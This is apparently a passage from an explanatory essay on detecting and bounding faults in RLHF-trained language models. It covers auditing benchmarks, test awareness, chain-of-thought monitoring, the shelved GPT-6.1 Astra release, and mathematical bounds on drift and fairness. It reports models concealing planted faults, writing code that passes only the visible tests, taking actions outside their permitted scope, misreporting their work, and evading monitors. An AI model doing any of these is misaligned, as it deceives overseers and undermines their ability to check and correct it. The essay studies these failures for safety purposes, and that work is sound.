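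Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which can start afresh on each run, with tools for chatting to the model, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. The agent succeeded in 13% of realistic runs, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If single-agent runs were independent, five of them would include at least one success about half the time. An auditor who does not know the answer would still have to recognise which report was correct.

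Anthropic found that tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and for searching the training data by meaning were key to the agent's success. In one run, the agent suspected from internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. Outside auditors usually have neither the training data nor access to a model's internals. Anthropic also used this challenge while developing the agent, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

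### Comparing tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for detecting a wider range of faults. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

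| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Supplying many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reading conversations held by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

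The agent could find flattery, which appears in most answers, through ordinary chat. Deference to mistaken users was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 when it could read Petri's longer conversations. But reading those conversations also distracted the agent from a fault concerning animal welfare, which it identified in 37 runs, down from 60.

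One planted fault resembles the targeted flattery that can result from training on users' ratings. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat, because it had no reason to say it worked there. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent investigated. On the two models with weaker training in concealment, it found the fault this way in 15 of 16 runs for one and 14 of 16 for the other.

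### Looking inside the model

In principle, a model's internal activity can reveal a fault that the model does not show during a test. *AuditBench* included several tools for examining this activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks it into features that people can label, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words.

These tools helped only in some conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each fault by training the model on either documents describing the behaviour or example conversations showing it. On models trained on documents and with weaker training in concealment, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training in concealment, agents with internal tools did nearly 4 points worse than agents with chat alone.

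The agents did not always reach the right conclusion, even with a good clue. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. The attempt to make models more honest made things worse, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents pursued those instead.

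A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, uses so little compute that it can run on every answer. But training it requires labelled examples of the fault, and it may not detect a different version of that fault. Wen and colleagues found that a probe trained on planted bugs failed to detect the errors that RLHF produced.

### Planted faults and unknown faults

The success rate for finding planted faults would apply to unknown faults only if the planted ones were a fair sample of them, which there is good reason to doubt. Researchers plant behaviours that they can describe in a sentence and have confirmed in tests, and their auditors know that there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant faults changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas faults from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

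The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker concealment, but 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with stronger concealment. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Faults from RLHF may be closer to those in the second group because they also come from examples of behaviour, although RLHF does not normally train a model to hide them.

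The detection rate affects how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. A clean result lowers that chance to about 10% if audits find 58% of such faults, but only to about 16% if they find 22%. The developer doesn't know which rate applies, and for an unfamiliar kind of fault the rate could be lower than either.

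False alarms are also hard to estimate, because *AuditBench* does not penalise an agent for the other nine guesses and every model in it has a planted fault. An auditor working on a real model would have to investigate each guess without knowing whether any was right.

### Models that recognise a test

All tests of behaviour assume that a model acts in the test as it would in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise, but will not bring it closer to 1%.

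Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release in September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that awareness of the simulation might have influenced the model. A model may attack targets more readily if it believes they are simulated. In some runs, Astra identified an action as outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless. AISI still counted these runs as failures to follow instructions, which seems right, since a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation could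 do serious damage.

Tests based on real conversations probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Anthropic used such tests when it had new Claude models continue conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This approach works less well for dangerous tasks, because testers cannot let a model attack real companies to find out whether it would.

### Written reasoning as evidence

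Researchers often learn from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, that it suspects a test or knows an action is forbidden. Developers also use a second model to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. This can catch a bad intention behind a harmless-looking answer, but only if the intention appears in the text. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on users' ratings usually described their harmful advice as good for the user, which a monitor could easily accept.

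GPT-6 Astra's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought compared with earlier models. OpenAI tested the model both under ordinary conditions and while encouraging it to evade monitoring. The decrease means that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

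OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulated attacks.

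Less informative reasoning also makes a monitor's results harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 conversations, its reasoning reveals this in 80 of them, and a monitor flags 90% of those, raising 72 alarms. If the next model misbehaves just as often but its reasoning reveals this in only 40 conversations, the same monitor raises 36 alarms, and the developer could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

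Changes in how models work could make failures harder to detect. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

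### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Imperfect tests can still prevent a bad release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In OpenAI's own tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

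One of the main weaknesses of human feedback is that evaluators who see only a model's summary of its work cannot check whether the summary is accurate. A test can address this weakness by comparing the model's report with a full log of its actions. The case is therefore good evidence that developers can detect inaccurate reports when they look for them and have such logs.

It is weaker evidence about faults that nobody was looking for. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several incidents that OpenAI disclosed only after they happened, including more than 50 cases in which its agents posted images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites.

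OpenAI has not said what caused the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If that reward comes from the tests that caught the fault, a later model could pass them by learning what they check, so OpenAI would need new tests to find out whether the fault was gone.

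### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Sampling limits what a test can establish even if the model never recognises it and the grader never makes a mistake. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

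With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example of a month's traffic. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. The bound also weakens quickly when the trials are not ideal.

| Result of 3,000 trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| No failures, independent trials, perfect grader | 0.1% |
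| One failure, independent trials, perfect grader | 0.16% |
| No failures recorded, but the grader misses half | 0.2% |
| No failures, but 30 trials on each of 100 prompts, and each prompt always passes or always fails | 3.0% |
| No failures, for a group that makes up 2% of users | 4.9% |

The last row follows from the group's size, since only about 60 of the 3,000 trials would involve its members. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a group of the same proportional size. A tester who suspects such a problem should sample the group separately, but this requires knowing which group is affected.

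Many published evaluations do not report this kind of uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Detecting differences between groups takes even more data. In the earlier example, a model recommended a senior post to 1% of applicants who wrote in mainstream English and 0.5% of those who wrote in African American Language. A tester would need about 4,700 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level.

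## What can be bounded mathematically

Tests of this size are expensive and cover only the gaps that someone has thought to look for. A mathematical bound could cover the rest. The most general bound uses the KL divergence from the reference model, which RLHF already penalises. This divergence limits how far the rate of any behaviour can move from its rate in the reference model, whatever the reward model favours.

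### From drift to a gap between groups

Take any yes-or-no property of an answer, such as whether it recommends a senior post. For one group of applicants, let p be the reference model's rate, q the trained policy's rate, and K the KL divergence between the two models on that group's prompts. Sorting answers into two kinds can only lose information, so the divergence between the two rates is at most K:

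q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the left side is at least 2(q − p)², so q differs from p by at most √(K/2).

The gap between two groups grows fastest when one group's rate rises and the other's falls. If the drift for each group is at most K, the gap can grow by at most

2·√(K/2) = √(2K).

A drift of 0.02 nats therefore allows the gap to grow by up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and a drift of 0.5 nats allows it to grow by up to 1. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out once the drift reaches 0.5 nats.

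Pinsker's inequality is close to exact for small drifts. In the sycophancy example with β = 1, agreement rose from 30% to 39%, with a KL divergence of 0.019 nats. At that divergence, the inequality allows a rise of at most 9.7 points, and the actual rise was 9.1.

The bound requires the drift for each group, but developers usually track the average over all prompts. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users, and training cuts its rate from 50% to 5% while leaving everyone else at 50%. The drift within the group is 0.49 nats, but the average over all users is 0.0099. Putting that average into √(2K) gives a limit of 14 percentage points, though the actual gap is 45. For two groups with shares w and 1 − w, the correct limit is √(K/(2w(1 − w))), where K is the average drift. For a 2% group, this limit reaches 100 points when the average drift is about 0.04 nats, so beyond that it rules out no possible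 gap.

### How much drift useful training needs

The divergence adds up over tokens, so half a nat is very little for a whole answer. A 200-token answer reaches it with an average drift of 0.0025 nats per token. Much of this drift may be harmless changes of wording, but the bound doesn't separate them from changes that matter.

Researchers, including Gao and colleagues, have commonly taken the KL divergence of best-of-N to be log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper limit and that the true value can be much lower. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million,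 the error with N = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats.

A lower divergence is little comfort in the two-answer case, since 0.69 nats is enough to take an answer from 50% to 100%. The better route is to skip Pinsker's inequality and bound the change in probability directly. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives such a limit for best-of-N. No rate can move by more than

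N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)).

The gap between two groups can grow by at most twice this amount. The last column of the table shows the gap that opens if both groups start at 50% and the reward favours the outcome in one group and disfavours it in the other.

| Answers drawn | Highest possible KL, in nats | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from Mroueh's formula | Gap that can really open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
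| 2 | 0.19 | 62 points | 50 points | 50 points |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93 points | 77 points | 75 points |
| 4 | 0.64 | None | 94 points | 88 points |
| 16 | 1.84 | None | None | Almost 100 points |

A sharper inequality would not help much, because choosing the best of four answers can turn equal treatment into a gap of 88 points if the reward model is bad enough.

Useful optimisation involves much more drift than this. Gao and colleagues drew 60,000 answers per prompt, which corresponds to up to 10 nats, and reinforcement learning drifts further than best-of-N for the same improvement. Even the sycophancy example with β = 0.1 uses 1 nat. A developer who kept drift low enough for a meaningful fairness bound would give up most of the improvement RLHF is meant to provide.

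The KL divergence constrains rare answers more tightly than Pinsker's inequality does. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit of about 50% for a divergence of half a nat. The actual maximum is about 5%, which is still a 50,000-fold increase.

### Accurate rewards and bad policies

Without a limit on drift, even a reward model with a very small average error cannot be guaranteed to produce a good policy.

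Rare, overrated answers like the one in the earlier example can dominate a policy's output even when the reward model's average error is tiny. Suppose every answer has a true value of 0.5 and the reward model scores it correctly, except for a set of worthless answers that it scores at 1. The reference model gives one of these once in a million attempts, so the average error over its answers is one millionth. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the worthless answers make up half of the policy's output at β = 0.036. At β = 0.03, they make up 95%, and the average true value falls from 0.5 to about 0.03.

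Moving the policy entirely onto those answers takes log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, of drift from the reference model. In general, an error that affects a share ε of the reference model's answers can spread to all of the policy's answers with log(1/ε) nats of drift. Each extra nat of permitted drift therefore requires the affected share to be about 2.7 times smaller to give the same protection. A developer who allows 10 nats would have to rule out errors affecting one answer in 22,000, for every kind of prompt.

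### When extreme errors are common

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and finds that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

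With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift. In the proof, the share of answers with errors above a threshold t is raised to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. Suppose c is 10 and the chance of an error above t is initially 1/t³. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives these answers 1% of the time and drifts by 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it gives them 0.001% of the time and drifts by 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the chance of a large error fell as e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats of drift at either threshold.

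If true quality is not heavy-tailed, such a tiny drift barely changes its average. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the reward is very high but there is no real improvement. The name overstates the result, because by Pinsker's inequality a policy this close to the reference model behaves like it in nearly every respect, so users lose the benefit of training but little else. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on the details of the training.

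They also show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling. This is because exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of a factor for quality and a factor for error. When the two are independent, the error factor averages out, and training improves quality exactly as it would with a perfect reward.

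The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where quality follows a standard normal distribution and only answers of middling quality, within one standard deviation of average, have any error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but their spread is twice that of quality. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. As the required score rises, average quality tends to 1, the top of the middling range, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Their point stands, because quality still stops improving however strict the selection.

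The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a small model and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter one, and both sets of scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out sequences with more extreme scores. Since measured overoptimisation curves turn downwards, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality, a case their positive theorem doesn't cover.

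Mroueh shows that if a score's distribution under the reference model has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average can rise by at most σ·√(2K), where K is the KL divergence from the reference model in nats. The same bound applies to a harm score, so average harm can rise by at most one standard deviation at 0.5 nats and four at 8 nats. No training algorithm can exceed this limit, but an increase of four standard deviations is large.

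### Fairness constraints on the reward model

A developer can also try to make the reward itself fair instead of limiting drift. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents FARO, a method that adds a penalty to reward-model training whenever a measure of fairness differs too much between groups. The penalty's weight increases for as long as the difference remains too large.

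FARO measures demographic parity by averaging, within each group, the probability that the reward model gives to each recorded choice, and it requires the averages to be close. These averages measure how well the reward model predicts each group's comparisons, which is less direct than the name "demographic parity" suggests. Suppose evaluators prefer the senior post 80% of the time for one group and the junior post 80% of the time for the other. A reward model that perfectly learns both patterns predicts them equally well, so its fairness violation is zero. If a policy starts by recommending the senior post to 50% of each group, training it on this reward model with β = 1 will lead it to recommend that post to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

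FARO handles the other two definitions similarly. For equalized odds, it compares averages separately for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. It also compares groups within a category such as an age band and calls this counterfactual fairness, but this is much weaker than testing how the same person would have fared in another group.

Choi and colleagues prove a certificate for the trained reward model. With high probability, its violation on new data exceeds the permitted level by no more than the sum of three terms. The first two come from imperfect optimisation, and more computation can shrink them. The third is proportional to

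√(log(1/δ)/n_min),

where δ is the chance that the certificate fails and n_min is the number of examples from the smallest group. The proof leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not produce a number for any particular model. If the constant were 1, a smallest group with 300 examples would add 10 points of uncertainty at 95% confidence, and reducing this to 1 point would take 30,000 examples. Combinations of attributes make the problem worse, because three genders and three kinds of employment already create nine groups. The proof also relies on convexity, a mathematical property that the training objectives of neural networks generally lack.

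The step from reward to policy matters most to users, but its proof is incomplete. Choi and colleagues claim that a policy trained on a FARO reward is at least as fair, apart from a small allowance, as one trained on an ordinary reward from the same data. They argue that a larger difference in reward between two answers produces a larger difference in probability, which is true for a single prompt. They then conclude, without showing why, that a smaller violation in the reward must mean a smaller gap between groups in the policy.

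That conclusion can fail. Suppose the reference model gives a favourable answer to 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. Evaluators choose the other answer 9 times out of 13 for group 1 and split evenly for group 2. With β = 1, ordinary training multiplies group 1's odds of a favourable answer by 4/9 and leaves group 2's odds unchanged, so both groups end at 40% and the gap disappears. Exact demographic parity in FARO's sense requires the two groups' average predictions to match. Group 2's average is 50% whatever the reward, because its choices split evenly. Group 1's average can match this only if the reward model scores the two answers equally. The fair reward is therefore flat, so training with it changes neither group's odds and the 20-point gap remains.

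In this example, the evaluators' uneven preferences happened to correct a bias in the reference model, and FARO removed the correction. In other cases, FARO will remove preferences that would have made a gap worse. The theorem's claim that FARO never does harm is false in general.

Choi and colleagues also state the √(2K) drift bound, but they average the divergence over all prompts, so the example of the 2% group contradicts their version. They present the bound as assurance that even aggressive training cannot worsen fairness arbitrarily, but under such training the only limit on the gap is that it can't exceed 100 points.

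The experiments are more encouraging than the theory, though they test something different. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on the PRISM dataset and used them to pick answers on BBQ, the test of reliance on stereotypes. The table gives the bias score for ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain the answer and the correct response is that it can't be determined. A score of zero means no bias.

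| Model | Original model | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on these questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 points. But the comparison is with the original language model, not an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so some or all of the improvement could come from reward training in general. A separate test on US employment records did include an ordinary classifier as a baseline, and the demographic gap fell from 3.7 points to 0.7 with no loss of accuracy.

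On BBQ, the reward model scored ready-made options, and in a toxicity test it picked the best of ten sampled answers. Choi and colleagues did not train a language model on the fair reward and measure its behaviour, so these results do not show whether the fairness transfers to a policy. FARO is a promising way to reduce bias in reward models, but it does not yet provide a working guarantee for the assistants trained on them.

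### A safety test on held-out data

A guarantee can also come from testing the finished policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds on Safe RLHF, an earlier method that collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons. It then trains the policy to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold, usually zero.

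Chittepu and colleagues set some prompts aside before training. They train with a stricter constraint than they need, to leave a margin, and then have the policy answer the held-out prompts. If the answers have average cost c and standard deviation s over m prompts, the test computes

upper limit = c + t·s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. The algorithm returns the policy only if the upper limit is below the threshold. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 0.04, so a policy with an average cost of −0.10 passes and one with −0.03 fails.

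The theorem limits to 10% the probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose true average cost is above the threshold. Unlike the drift bound, this guarantee is informative at realistic sample sizes, and it holds however far the policy has moved from the reference model. The same test would work for a model trained by any method other than RLHF.

The 10% is a share of all runs of the algorithm, not the chance that a returned policy is unsafe. Suppose 95 of 100 candidate policies are just over the threshold and 10% of them pass the test, as do half of the five safe ones. About four in five of the returned policies are then unsafe, even though the theorem still holds. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If a developer retrains after each failed test and every new policy is just over the threshold, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes within ten attempts, even with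 fresh prompts each time.

The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless extreme costs are common. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if costs have known limits, but it needs a wider margin. For costs between −10 and 10, the margin in the example grows from 0.04 to 0.34.

The test certifies the cost model's average output, but the meaning of that number is uncertain. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every cost could therefore turn a pass into a failure without changing any of the cost model's predictions. Safe RLHF helps give zero a meaning by adding training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and the costs of harmless answers down. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so their comparisons don't tie a cost of zero to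 an acceptable level of harm.

An average can also hide rare, serious failures. If 99 answers each score −2 for harm and one dangerous answer scores 10, the average is −1.88, which passes easily. Comparisons don't record how much worse one answer is than another, so a catastrophic answer may score only a few points worse than a rude one.

In the main check of the theorem, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All 30 policies passed the test, and all were safe by the cost model's standard on a larger set of prompts. Even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised 10% limit. The runs were not fully independent, because they resampled the same data. More importantly, none of the policies tested was unsafe, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject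 an unsafe one. In a second experiment with five thresholds, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers ran each only once.

Some evidence comes from outside the cost model. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. It rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. The stricter constraint therefore seems to have improved the answers somewhat, though the test was small and the judge was another AI.

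Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use. That distribution may change if users rephrase requests to avoid detection, or if harmful prompts that were rare in the sample become common.

### Bounds relative to a starting point

Each of these results bounds a measured quantity: a divergence, the accuracy of predicted preferences, or the output of a cost model. Separate evidence is needed to show that the quantity tracks harm or unfairness. Each result also holds for a particular population of prompts or people, and the protection is weakest for small groups and for users who behave unlike the sample.

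Most of these guarantees also take the reference model as given. The agreement penalty from Shapira and colleagues stops sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level but does not reduce that level. Chittepu and colleagues count "no solution found" as safe by definition, but a developer who then falls back on the original model has no evidence that it would pass the test. The drift bound limits only how much training can widen an existing gap. If the reference model already recommends senior posts to one group 20 points more often than to another, the bound for a drift of 0.02 nats allows a final gap of up to 40 points.
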